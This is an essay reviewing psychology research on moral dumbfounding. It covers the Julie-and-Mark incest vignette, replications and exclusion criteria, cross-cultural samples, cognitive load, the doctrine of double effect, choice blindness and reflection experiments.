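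The table gives the number of people who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", out of those who remained after each kind of exclusion.

| Who was excluded | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason (Royzman's criteria) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only those who endorsed a reason and had typed it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
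| As above, but those citing harm must also apply it consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than early reports suggested. Their percentages leave out the participants they excluded. As a share of everyone who took part, 7%, 9% and 14% were dumbfounded under the strictest test in each survey. The totals behind these figures also include people who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong and so had no judgment to defend. Of the 540 people who still called the act wrong on the critical slide, 129 (24%) said they couldn't think of a reason.

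The two groups' data are more alike than their conclusions. Under Royzman's criteria, 11 of the 118 people left in the three surveys were dumbfounded. That is 9%, close to the 1 in 14 that Royzman and colleagues found, and 1.5% of all 723 participants. Nobody interviewed these 11, and an interview might have shown that some meant something else. But they called the act wrong and could not think of a reason, even though they believed that no harm would follow and that harmless norm-breaking is acceptable. This is decent evidence that some people are dumbfounded even on the most demanding definition.

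### Which criteria are more accurate

McHugh and colleagues argue that their criteria are also more accurate, and they test this using the people who answered "There is nothing wrong". These people didn't condemn the siblings, so no reason for condemning them can have guided their judgment. The researchers call it a false exclusion when the criteria exclude one of these people for having such a reason. Royzman's criteria falsely excluded 12 of 22 people in Study 1, 20 of 36 in Study 2, and 66 of 125 in Study 3, more than half each time. Requiring people to have typed the reason as well reduced the false exclusions to 1, 3 and 7, which is under 10% in every study. Adding the consistency condition reduced the last two numbers to 1 and 6.

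This confirms that people can expect harm, or believe in a general rule, without condemning the siblings. It is much weaker evidence about which criteria are better, because the test detects only false exclusions, and criteria that excluded nobody would make none. To show that their criteria are more accurate overall, McHugh and colleagues would also need to know how often those criteria class people who do have a reason as dumbfounded, which the surveys can't measure.

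Some evidence suggests that people who appear dumbfounded often hold a belief that would serve as a reason, but don't offer it when asked on a slide how the act could be wrong. Of the 129 people who said they couldn't think of a reason, 118 (91%) had endorsed either the harm or the rule when asked about it directly. The figure was 95% among those who said they could provide a reason and 54% among those who saw nothing wrong. On this measure, the apparently dumbfounded people closely resembled those who said they could provide a reason.

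Royzman would say that participants who believed the act was harmful held this reason back because they had read on the critical slide that there was no harm. McHugh would say that the belief had nothing to do with their judgment. The surveys can't settle this, partly because participants answered the questions about harm after seeing that slide, so some may have first thought of the harm when the researchers suggested it.

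### The demand for consistency

The consistency condition is hard to meet. McHugh and colleagues tested whether people apply the harm principle, which they summarise as the view that it is wrong for two people to engage in an activity where harm may occur. They asked participants how right or wrong it is for two people to do something that could harm either of them, whether boxing is wrong, and whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong. In Study 2, only one of 111 people applied the principle consistently across all three questions.

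Hardly anyone believes that principle, though, and a person can object to what Julie and Mark did on grounds of harm without believing it. She may think that rugby players accept a known risk of injury for a worthwhile sport, whereas the siblings risked an irreplaceable relationship for one night's fun. Her objection is consistent with allowing rugby, because she is weighing the kind of harm, its likelihood and the purpose of the activity. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

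The order of the questions also affected the answers. People who were asked about boxing or contact sports first judged risky activities in general less harshly than those who started with the general question. The researchers think the sports reminded people of cases where risk is acceptable. If so, people were sensibly using examples to correct an overbroad principle.

Suppose a man condemns eating dogs because of the suffering involved, but eats pork from pigs that have suffered as much. His inconsistency is some evidence that suffering doesn't drive his judgment about dogs, since it doesn't stop him from eating pigs. But he may also have avoided thinking about pigs because he likes bacon. Either way, he can give a relevant reason for his judgment about dogs, so it would be a mistake to call him dumbfounded, though he still needs to explain why he eats pork.

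So the condition excludes reasons that people hold but apply inconsistently, as well as reasons that only look inconsistent because the researchers stated them too broadly. It added only one person to those counted as dumbfounded in Study 2, but 17 in Study 3.

The requirement that people type the reason unprompted accounts for most of the effect of the revised criteria. It is also easier to defend, because a person who relied on a reason should often be able to name it. But people asked to explain a verdict in a text box tend to give only one of their reasons. A participant who typed "they're brother and sister, it's disgusting" might have mentioned the damage to the relationship if asked to say more. The requirement also excludes all tacit reasons.

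The best estimate therefore depends on what counts as dumbfounding. For this story, a little under a fifth of everyone asked, or about a quarter of those who still condemn the act, say they can't think of a reason while keeping their judgment. The share who have no relevant belief to appeal to is closer to one or two in a hundred.

### China, India and the Middle East

All these participants came from Western countries or were recruited online from places where English is widely spoken. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the critical slide in China, in India and with a mixed group drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They had a theoretical reason to expect dumbfounding there too, since they think people learn to classify acts as wrong much as they learn other categories, often without learning any reasons.

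The 165 Chinese participants were students at one university; 42 judged four stories and 123 judged only Cannibal. The 181 Indians judged the same four stories in English. For the mixed group of 253, the researchers replaced Incest and Cannibal, which they thought might cause offence, with two stories from Haidt's earlier work. In Promise, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't. In Dog, a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it.

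The researchers counted only admissions of no reasons. The last column shows how many people gave that answer for at least one story.

| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Cannibal | Promise | Dog | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, four stories (42) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% | – | – | 50% |
| China, one story (123) | – | – | – | 38% | – | – | – |
| India (181) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% | – | – | 49% |
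| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) | 12% | 19% | – | – | 9% | 16% | 39% |

The figures in the bottom row are slightly too low because the 253 includes the 28 to 43 people who gave no answer for each story. Among those who answered, the rates ranged from 10% for Promise to 23% for Trolley.

Half the people were dumbfounded at least once, but four stories gave each person four chances. If each person's answers had been independent, about 63% of people in China and 59% in India would have been dumbfounded at least once, given the rates for the separate stories. The actual figures were lower, so people dumbfounded by one story were somewhat more likely to be dumbfounded by another. Still, dumbfounding was not confined to a small group of unusually inarticulate people.

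The Trolley scenario produced the most dumbfounding in both India and the mixed sample, which is surprising if dumbfounding comes from harmless taboos. Paul kills a man in this scenario, so the objection that researchers have removed the harm doesn't apply. Participants presumably struggled to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which philosophers also disagree about. Some participants may have meant that they couldn't think of a reason good enough to outweigh the five lives.

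The results for Heinz are harder to trust. In the Chinese sample, 28 of the 42 people chose one of the two answers that call the behaviour wrong, but only 10 rated it as wrong immediately afterwards. For Trolley the numbers were 31 and 19, and for Incest and Cannibal they matched exactly. People may have been unsure whether the questions about Heinz concerned him or the druggist, or some may have chosen "I can provide a valid reason" because they had a reason for a different verdict. Whatever the cause, some of those recorded as dumbfounded over Heinz in China may never have condemned anyone. The Indian figures for Trolley are more reliable, because 140 people chose an answer calling the act wrong and 123 then rated it as wrong, a gap of 17 that is too small to account for the 47 who were dumbfounded.

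In India, the Heinz story produced the least dumbfounding, as it had in Virginia. But when McHugh and colleagues grouped Heinz with Trolley as reasoning stories and compared them with Incest and Cannibal, the type of story made no significant difference in either China or India. The contrast in the original experiment may reflect the Heinz story more than a general difference between two kinds of moral problem.

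Counterarguments barely changed the average judgment, except for a clear shift on Promise. On a seven-point scale where 1 is morally wrong, the Chinese average for Incest was 2.9 both before and after, and for Cannibal it rose from 1.5 to 1.6. The Indian average for Incest rose from 2.6 to 2.9, which was not statistically significant. In the three earlier surveys, the number who condemned Julie and Mark similarly fell only from 545 to 510 out of 723. For Promise, the average rose from 3.9 to 4.4, and the number who condemned the son fell from 75 to 47. People were close to neutral about him to begin with, and Haidt's model predicts that argument works best on mild reactions.

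These samples don't represent their countries. Nearly everyone was a student or a graduate, and the Indian and mixed samples were recruited partly through participants' own contacts. *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, a master's thesis from New Zealand (Henderson, 2024), suggests that dumbfounding might not occur in religious cultures. The experiments try to remove explanations based on harm and justice, which secular Westerners tend to rely on, but a religious person may still be able to explain that the act is impure or disrespectful. The 2023 results count against the idea that dumbfounding is completely absent from religious cultures, since 133 of the Indian participants were Hindu and 168 of the mixed sample were Muslim. Religious people may still be dumbfounded less often than others in the same country.

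### Dumbfounding under distraction

Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that distraction increases dumbfounding but does not change judgments. McHugh's group did not clearly reproduce this result in its first experiments on distraction.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, describe four such experiments with the incest story. In the first, 33 students memorised a string of eight letters and digits before reading the story, and 33 others did not. Fewer of the distracted students said they could give a reason (12 against 21), but they were not more dumbfounded (6 against 7). More of them said there was nothing wrong (15 against 5). This conflicts with Haidt and Björklund's result, because distraction seemed to make people give up the judgment itself, not just their defence of it.

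In the other three experiments, which took place online, the distraction was remembering a pattern of dots. The first found no effect, possibly because the comparison group also had to remember dots. The next gave the comparison group no dots to remember and found more dumbfounding with distraction (25%) than without it (8%), as Haidt and Björklund would expect. The last found no significant difference. However, the distracted group also did no worse on a reading test that distraction should have made harder, so the dots may not have distracted them much.

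McHugh and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that distraction significantly reduced reason-giving. The pooled figure is unreliable because, for one experiment, they compared people who had taken the memory task seriously with people who hadn't, instead of comparing the groups they had assigned. Those two kinds of people may differ in many other ways. When the assigned groups are used, 50% of distracted participants gave reasons and 23% were dumbfounded, compared with 62% and 16% of the others. These figures are also questionable, because in two of the experiments the researchers dropped people who did badly on a memory task that only the distracted group had to do.

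A much larger experiment has since supported Haidt and Björklund's view. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a study of 1,686 people that tested a prediction registered in advance. Distraction reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding, but did not change people's judgments. The sample was four times as large as the earlier ones combined, so this result deserves far more weight than the drop in condemnation among 66 students.

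Research on moral dilemmas also suggests that verdicts are hard to disturb in this way. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments on dilemmas like Trolley, where harming one person saves others. The manipulations, which included distraction and time pressure, had no significant overall effect on judgments. The verdicts may not depend on deliberation, or the manipulations may have been too weak to interfere with it.

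The distraction results support Haidt's view that reaching a verdict takes less effort than defending it. They don't show that the verdict never depended on reasons, since someone who worked out years ago why incest is wrong could now remember the conclusion without going through the reasoning again. They also make it harder to conclude that people have no reasons just because they say they can't think of any. If remembering a few dots is enough to make some people say this, those people would presumably have thought of a reason without the distraction.

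## Reasons that guide judgment but cannot be stated

Someone who can't think of a reason while memorising dots may find one once she stops. A tacit reason guides her judgment, but she can't state it however long she tries. For example, anyone who grew up speaking English hears that "a wooden old lovely table" is wrong and "a lovely old wooden table" is right, but few people can state the rule, even though they follow it every day.

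People who can't say why they hold a judgment may still have a reason for it, since the table shows that people can't report every consideration that guides them. But it is too easy to appeal to tacit reasons. When a student has run out of arguments against what Julie and Mark did, a sympathetic observer can always credit her with one more that she can't express. The claim needs evidence beyond her own account, and the best evidence is the pattern of her judgments. If her verdict changes whenever one feature of a case changes and everything else stays the same, that feature is guiding her, whatever she says about it.

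### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used this method to study three principles. The action principle is that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. The contact principle is that harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it. The intention principle is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it.

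The researchers wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed only in action, contact, or intention. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff sees a man about to fall in the same way and chooses not to pull a lever that would prevent it, so comparing him with Evan tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man off the footbridge, so comparing him with Evan tests contact. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man onto that track. The diversion would have saved the five even if the man had not been there, so his death is only a side effect, and comparing Dennis with Evan tests intention.

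On a website, 332 people rated 30 such dilemmas from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed people up to five pairs that they themselves had rated as a principle predicts, and asked them to explain why their ratings differed. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two cases that could account for the ratings. The table shows how the 526 usable explanations divided, with some falling into more than one row.

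| What people did when asked to explain | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that fitted their ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Offered a principle that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Said they were unsure or couldn't explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Said they had made a mistake, or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

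These are shares of explanations rather than of people, since one person could explain several pairs. They still show a large gap between the principles people follow and those they can state. In 95% of the sufficient explanations, people named the principle that the pair was designed to test.

The intention figure may be too low. In five of the six intention pairs, the average difference in ratings was half a point or less, and individuals varied a good deal around it. The researchers asked only about ratings that fitted the principle, so they will have included some people who had rated the two cases differently by accident and were correct to say "I clicked the wrong button." But the three principles still differed after the researchers adjusted for the size of the difference in ratings, so accidents probably don't account for most of the gap between 32% and 81%.

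The contact results show that a tacit reason can explain a judgment without justifying it. People could usually see that Frank had touched the victim and Evan hadn't, but some then rejected this as a reason to judge the two men differently. One wrote that pulling a line had fooled them by seeming more passive than pushing a man, and that this was now hard to justify.

Stating a principle doesn't end dumbfounding either. Most people could say that Evan acted and Jeff didn't, but as Cushman and colleagues point out, they might have had no answer if asked next why harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. Haidt's interviewer was asking this deeper kind of question, because his students already knew that their principle was "brothers and sisters shouldn't have sex". So the experiment by Cushman and colleagues shows that tacit considerations affect moral judgment, but it can't show that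 the Virginia students had any.

### The doctrine of double effect

The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, holds that harming someone for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect and not the necessary means. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested it on about 5,000 visitors to the same website, beginning with two famous cases. In one, Denise turns a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, and 89% of people found this permissible. In the other, Frank shoves a heavy man in front of the train to save the five, and only 11% did.

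Comparing Denise with Frank doesn't isolate the doctrine, because Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a new danger. The study therefore included Ned and Oscar, who can each throw a switch that sends the train round a loop leading back to the five. On Ned's loop, a heavy man will stop the train. On Oscar's, a heavy object will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Only Ned needs the man to be there. Ned's action seemed permissible to 56% of people and Oscar's to 72%, a real difference but a far smaller one than between Denise and Frank.

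The researchers then examined the explanations from 597 people who had approved of Denise and condemned Frank. They set aside 267 that were blank or relied on invented facts, such as that men walking on railway lines are reckless. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% failed to name a factual difference between the cases, although the researchers would have accepted any difference. Many said that Denise was right because five lives outweigh one and Frank was wrong because killing is wrong, without noticing that each argument applied equally to the other case.

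Of the people who had studied moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient answer, compared with 27% of the others. But their verdicts on Denise and Frank were almost identical to everyone else's. Studying philosophy seems to have changed how people explained their verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves, which counts against the view that the principles people state produce their verdicts.

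The figures for Ned and Oscar are much less reliable. Hardly anyone who judged both cases in one sitting judged them differently, so the researchers wrote to people who had seen only one case and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's action permissible but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of their explanations, and only three of the remaining 23 were sufficient. That is 13%, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

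### An unconscious moral grammar

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, offer an explanation of why people follow moral principles they can't state. They argue that all humans have a moral faculty that works much as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks the language faculty works. It analyses an action's causes and consequences and produces a judgment, but people aren't aware of the rules it applies. The philosopher Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail have developed the same analogy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls it perhaps the most influential account to combine innate and cultural factors.

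If this is right, verdicts should vary little with education or religion, and people should draw the distinctions without having been taught them. The 2007 results fit, since every subgroup large enough to test, by age, religion, schooling and nationality, among other groupings, approved of Denise more than of Frank. However, more than four in five of the people in that comparison were American and all of them answered in English, so a shared upbringing could also explain the agreement.

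In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) thinks that years of evidence count against a single innate system and that moral judgment comes mostly from learning. People's difficulty in stating the doctrine of double effect doesn't help to decide whether the doctrine is innate or learned, because people can find it just as hard to state what they have learned.

### Intuition as learned sensitivity

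The philosopher Peter Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, defends intuition as the product of a flexible learning system. Greene recounts Railton's main example, an invented defence attorney who has presented overwhelming evidence but senses, without being able to say how, that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual cool, meticulous style, speaks from conviction, and wins. Years in court have taught her to read juries.

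Railton thinks people who condemn Julie and Mark may be doing something similar. In his phrase, the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and people with a lifetime's experience of families and lovers can sense this danger even if they can't defend their judgment to an interviewer. Their sense of danger is a tacit version of the worry about harm that many students had voiced.

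In *Moral Learning* (2017), Railton argues that people acquire such sensitivity through the same general processes they use to learn about the physical world, without an innate moral faculty. He draws on research showing that when a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity traces both routes it has taken and shortcuts it has never tried. He suggests that people can similarly extend their experience to new moral situations.

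On this account, judgments should follow cues about danger and trustworthiness, including cues not covered by any familiar principle. Railton offered some evidence from polls of his ethics students about two stories. In Wave, you wave at five workers to get them off a trolley track, but a sixth man sees you, steps onto the track and dies. In Beckon, you beckon a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. Nobody uses force in either story, yet 87% of the students approved of waving and only 42% approved of beckoning. When asked about a roommate who had done one or the other, 79% said they would trust the beckoner less, while 68% said they would trust the waver as much as before. Railton took this to mean that people were judging what sort of person would do each thing.

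A simpler explanation is that the man in Wave dies as a side effect, while the man in Beckon dies as a means. In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) wrote two more stories, one in which waving kills a man as a means and one in which beckoning kills him as a side effect, and gave all four to 305 students. The gesture made no difference to whether students thought you should act, but changing the death from a means to a side effect raised approval by more than 50 percentage points.

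In a second study, with 2,213 people and a wider set of stories, approval fell when an action involved physical force and fell about twice as much when it used harm as a means. People were also more willing to recommend an action if they would trust a friend who took it. Railton would expect this, but McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether distrust leads to disapproval or follows from it.

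The replication removes the best reason to think the students were responding to the betrayal in a friendly gesture. Railton's general account is still consistent with the results, since people could also learn from experience to be wary of anyone who uses others as a means. But that is partly because almost any pattern of judgments could reflect something people have learned, unless the theory also specifies what experience they had.

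For incest, that experience is hard to identify. Few people have seen how a sexual relationship between siblings turns out. They would have to extend what they know about jealousy, secrets and family quarrels, which is possible, but that experience is much less direct than an attorney's after facing hundreds of juries.

### Acts that nobody discusses

Another explanation centres on the rarity of such experience. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that people learn to class an act as wrong by repeatedly seeing others treat it as wrong, until the response becomes habitual. People argue about lying and theft, so they also learn the reasons against them. When incest comes up, someone expresses disgust and changes the subject, so people learn only that it is considered wrong. A committee of the Scottish Parliament even dismissed a petition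 to legalise incest without discussing it.

People also have trouble explaining judgments that aren't moral. In experiments that McHugh and colleagues cite, subjects struggled to explain why they had classed an imaginary creature as a cat or not a cat. The theory implies that people should most often be dumbfounded by acts that everyone condemns and nobody talks about. Incest and cannibalism fit, but the large number of people dumbfounded by pushing a man in front of a trolley fits less well, because people constantly discuss killing.

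The doctrine of double effect is even harder for this theory to explain. Nobody grows up watching others condemn Ned and accept what Oscar did. McHugh and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't directly predict the distinction, though they think people could absorb it from others who already draw it. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain where those others got it.

This explanation also differs from the previous two in allowing that a person who can't justify her judgment has no tacit reason for it. According to Hauser or Railton, something relevant about the act is guiding her, though she can't name it. If she has only learned to class incest among wrong acts, she may not have grasped any grounds for the taboo, even if good ones once existed.

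### Leaving the reasons to other people

Someone else could also know the reasons for a person's moral judgment. Most people know not to mix bleach with ammonia but couldn't describe the reaction. They rely on chemists for that, and nobody thinks them irrational. People may rely in the same way on parents, clergy, lawyers or better-read friends to know the reasons for a moral rule. On this view, dumbfounding reveals more about how people reason together than about how an individual reaches a verdict, and an interviewer who questions someone alone cuts them off from the people they reason with.

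An easy test would be to let people who are stuck over Julie and Mark consult whomever they like and come back a day later. If they were relying on others for their reasons, many should return with arguments they find satisfying, and they should often know in advance whom to ask. In the interviews and surveys on dumbfounding, people have instead answered on their own. The comparison with chemistry is also imperfect, because chemists know why the mixture is dangerous, while everyone who holds a taboo may be assuming that someone else knows the reason for it.

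These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably explain different judgments. Moral grammar and learned sensitivity better explain the judgments about Ned and Oscar, where people draw a fine distinction in a situation they have never met. Judgments about incest fit habitual categorization better, because the verdict is crude and nearly universal and hardly anyone has relevant experience. Cushman and colleagues also concluded, from the differences between their three principles, that moral judgment must involve more than one system.

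### Defending positions one never took

Conversely, people can give reasons for a judgment they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People failed to notice 87% of the switches at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference in how certain, specific, emotional or complex people's explanations were for switched and genuine choices.

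Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They surveyed people on paper about general moral principles and controversies then in the news. They then asked people to explain their positions, after a magic trick built into the form had reversed two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently and without hedging for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

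If intuitions are as robust as Haidt supposes, rereading a case should help people reject a false record of their judgment. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tested this by asking people whether various acts were wrong, then showing them some of the acts again with their answers reversed. Half saw the reversed answer while they reread the description. The other half saw it only after rereading, when they had had a chance to react afresh. On Haidt's view the second group should have rejected the reversed answer more often, but they did not.

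Later work suggests that people are less blind to the switch than they appear. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they reported nothing wrong. The switch also didn't change their voting intentions. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that many detect the switch but don't mention it. Those who do miss it may have had only a faint idea of their choice.

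Participants who notice a switch but keep quiet resemble Royzman's students, who dropped their reasons to suit an interviewer. Their silence makes the results less alarming as evidence about self-knowledge. But it makes their explanations no more trustworthy, because someone who notices the switch and still explains the answer as her own is giving a plausible argument on request for a view she doesn't hold.

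A stated reason is good evidence of what a person considers a respectable justification and can put together at short notice. It is weak evidence of what produced her judgment, unless her verdicts on other cases change depending on whether that reason applies. The action principle passes this test, but as Cushman and colleagues say, people may have worked it out only when someone asked. Failure to state a reason is also poor evidence that no principle guided the judgment, because most people who plainly distinguish means from side effects can't state that distinction.

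### Telling a sound alarm from a habit

Imagine two nurses on a ward for newborn babies. Ruth looks at a baby whose readings are normal and feels certain that something is wrong. She can't say what, but she insists on a blood test, and it shows an infection. Without realising it, she has responded to a slight greyness and slackness she has seen in other sick babies. Dana feels the same alarm about the baby in the corner cot, and she can't explain it either. A baby died in that cot during her first month on the ward, and she has felt uneasy about every baby placed there since.

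Interviewing Ruth and Dana won't help much. Both are sincere and dumbfounded, and if a colleague presses Dana, she may come up with a better story than Ruth. One dramatic success doesn't settle it either, since sooner or later a baby in the corner cot will fall ill and the staff will remember Dana as having known.

Writing down every alarm before anyone knows the outcome would help. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 babies develop an infection in a year, and each nurse raises the alarm about 40. Choosing 40 babies at random would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20. So if Ruth catches 12 and Dana catches one, Ruth is detecting something and Dana is doing about as well as chance.

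A record like this shows that a nurse's alarm is reliable but not what sets it off. To find the cause, an observer can use the method of matched cases. The observer could move a healthy baby into the corner cot, or show both nurses films of the same baby with its colour slightly altered, and see whose alarm changes.

The nurses' histories also matter. Greene argues that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner has seen a representative range of cases and received feedback that reflects her goals. Ruth has seen hundreds of babies and usually found out which were ill, whereas Dana learned from a single death. Greene adds that someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba, so even Ruth's instinct might fail her on a ward for the elderly. A last check is to show each nurse when her alarm has proved right or wrong. If the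 alarm still responds to experience, it should weaken in the kinds of cases where it is repeatedly false, though a habit may fade slowly even after she knows better.

Much of this also applies to moral judgments. Researchers can vary the story of Julie and Mark one detail at a time, for instance by having the siblings grow up apart, and see which changes make people judge them less harshly. They can also ask where people's reactions came from. Checking the track record of moral judgments is harder, because it requires an outcome that everyone accepts as the test. Evidence about families can confirm or refute people's alarm about incest if that alarm is a forecast that families will suffer, but not if it is the judgment that incest is wrong even when nobody suffers. Greene worries that in moral disputes between groups, the only feedback people get is their own side's approval, which would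 reinforce prejudices as effectively as insights.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies to Railton that sophisticated learning doesn't by itself entitle philosophers to rely on their intuitions, and that they should give reasons to trust them. These reasons need not be the ones the intuition was tracking. The ward's records would be grounds for acting on Ruth's alarm even if no one ever worked out what she was seeing.

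## Do unexplained judgments survive longer reflection and better arguments?

The ward could record Ruth's and Dana's alarms for a year, but Haidt's interviewer had only one session with each student and spent only some minutes of it on Julie and Mark. A student who still condemned the siblings at the end had held out against a stranger, but she might have changed her mind later. She had also heard little in favour of what they did. The interviewer mostly attacked her own arguments, so her judgment may never have been tested against a good argument for the other side.

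A short challenge like this takes minutes and targets the reasons a person has just given. In a harder test, she hears a good argument for the opposite verdict and has time to think it over. The hardest test is the passage of years, during which she may hear many arguments, get to know people who do what she condemns, and see her friends change their minds.

Judgments usually pass the short challenge, as they did in the surveys by McHugh and colleagues. The longer tests have more mixed results.

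### Two minutes to think about incest

In an experiment published in 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had 142 subjects from a Harvard study pool read the story of Julie and Mark, followed by an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Half read a strong argument: people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The others read a weak one, that the siblings' lovemaking added to the love in the world. Half of each group rated the act immediately, and the other half had to think for two minutes first.

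The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who had waited before answering, but not among those who answered immediately. The effect was small, but we would expect it if people can reason their way to a moral judgment when they have time. It is also some evidence against Haidt's view that private thought does not change strong intuitions.

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students and did not find this pattern. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, an earlier report in Czech, gives the 347 students' average ratings from the first attempt, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

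| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Thought for two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument did better by 0.15 of a point among people who answered immediately and by 0.14 among those who had waited, differences that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the sample to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original one. In the second attempt, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was about the same with or without time to think.

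Herec and colleagues suggest that the Harvard subjects may have been more liberal, since they found the act considerably more acceptable overall, and according to Haidt's model, arguments work best on mild reactions. The Czech students, who answered on their phones in a lecture hall, may instead have been shy about calling incest acceptable, although the researchers had spread them out and asked them not to look at each other's screens. Any of these could explain the difference, but the two replications together had more than seven times as many people as the original, so the most likely explanation is that two minutes' thought does not make a good argument for incest much more persuasive.

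This falls far short of showing that the judgment would survive serious reflection, because the students had only two minutes to think about one paragraph and nobody to discuss it with. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that read no argument, so it can't show how many people either argument persuaded.

The paper's other experiment has fared no better. People judged dilemmas in which killing one person saves others, and either before or after that they solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents. Paxton and his colleagues thought that catching such mistakes would make people reflective. Those who did the puzzles first rated the killing as more acceptable, 3.77 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale. Pereira (2024), in *Replication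 of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes two later attempts that found no significant difference, one with averages of 3.19 and 2.99 and the other with 3.54 and 3.66. A third attempt, with a different dilemma and fewer than 20 people, did find one. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, records two attempts and counts both as failures.

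People who are reflective by habit judge incest differently. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports that American adults who did well on puzzles like the bat and ball were less inclined to treat sex between adult siblings as a moral matter. Their politics, age, education and views on sexual morals did not fully account for this. Perhaps years of second-guessing their first reactions had weakened the taboo in a way that two minutes of reflection can't. It is also possible that reflection played no part, and that people who enjoy puzzles feel taboos less strongly to begin with.

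### Looking for a reason before deciding

People given extra time don't necessarily use it to reason. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports an experiment with about 1,100 people. Those who had to hurry chose the greater good in 48.6% of moral dilemmas, and those who had to wait did so in 45.3%, a difference that was not significant.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. One group was told to go with its gut reactions to 48 dilemmas. Another was told to think of reasons that would justify its answers, and knew it would have to explain some of those answers at the end.

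The 48 dilemmas were 12 stories in four versions each. In two versions, acting would break a moral rule by harming someone. In the other two, a moral rule demanded the action because it would protect someone from harm. Within each pair, the benefits of acting outweighed the costs in one version but not in the other. Someone who cares only about rules will refuse to act in the first pair and act in the second, whatever the benefits, while someone who cares only about consequences will act whenever the benefits outweigh the costs. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate how much weight each group gave to rules and to consequences, on scales from 0 to 1.

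Thinking about reasons raised the weight people gave to rules in every experiment, from 0.40 to 0.49 in the first, 0.56 to 0.62 in the second, and 0.61 to 0.67 in the third. It raised the weight on consequences only in the second. In the third experiment, another group thought about their gut reactions before answering and gave rules a weight of only 0.59. The groups spent about the same time on the dilemmas, so what people thought about mattered more than how long they took.

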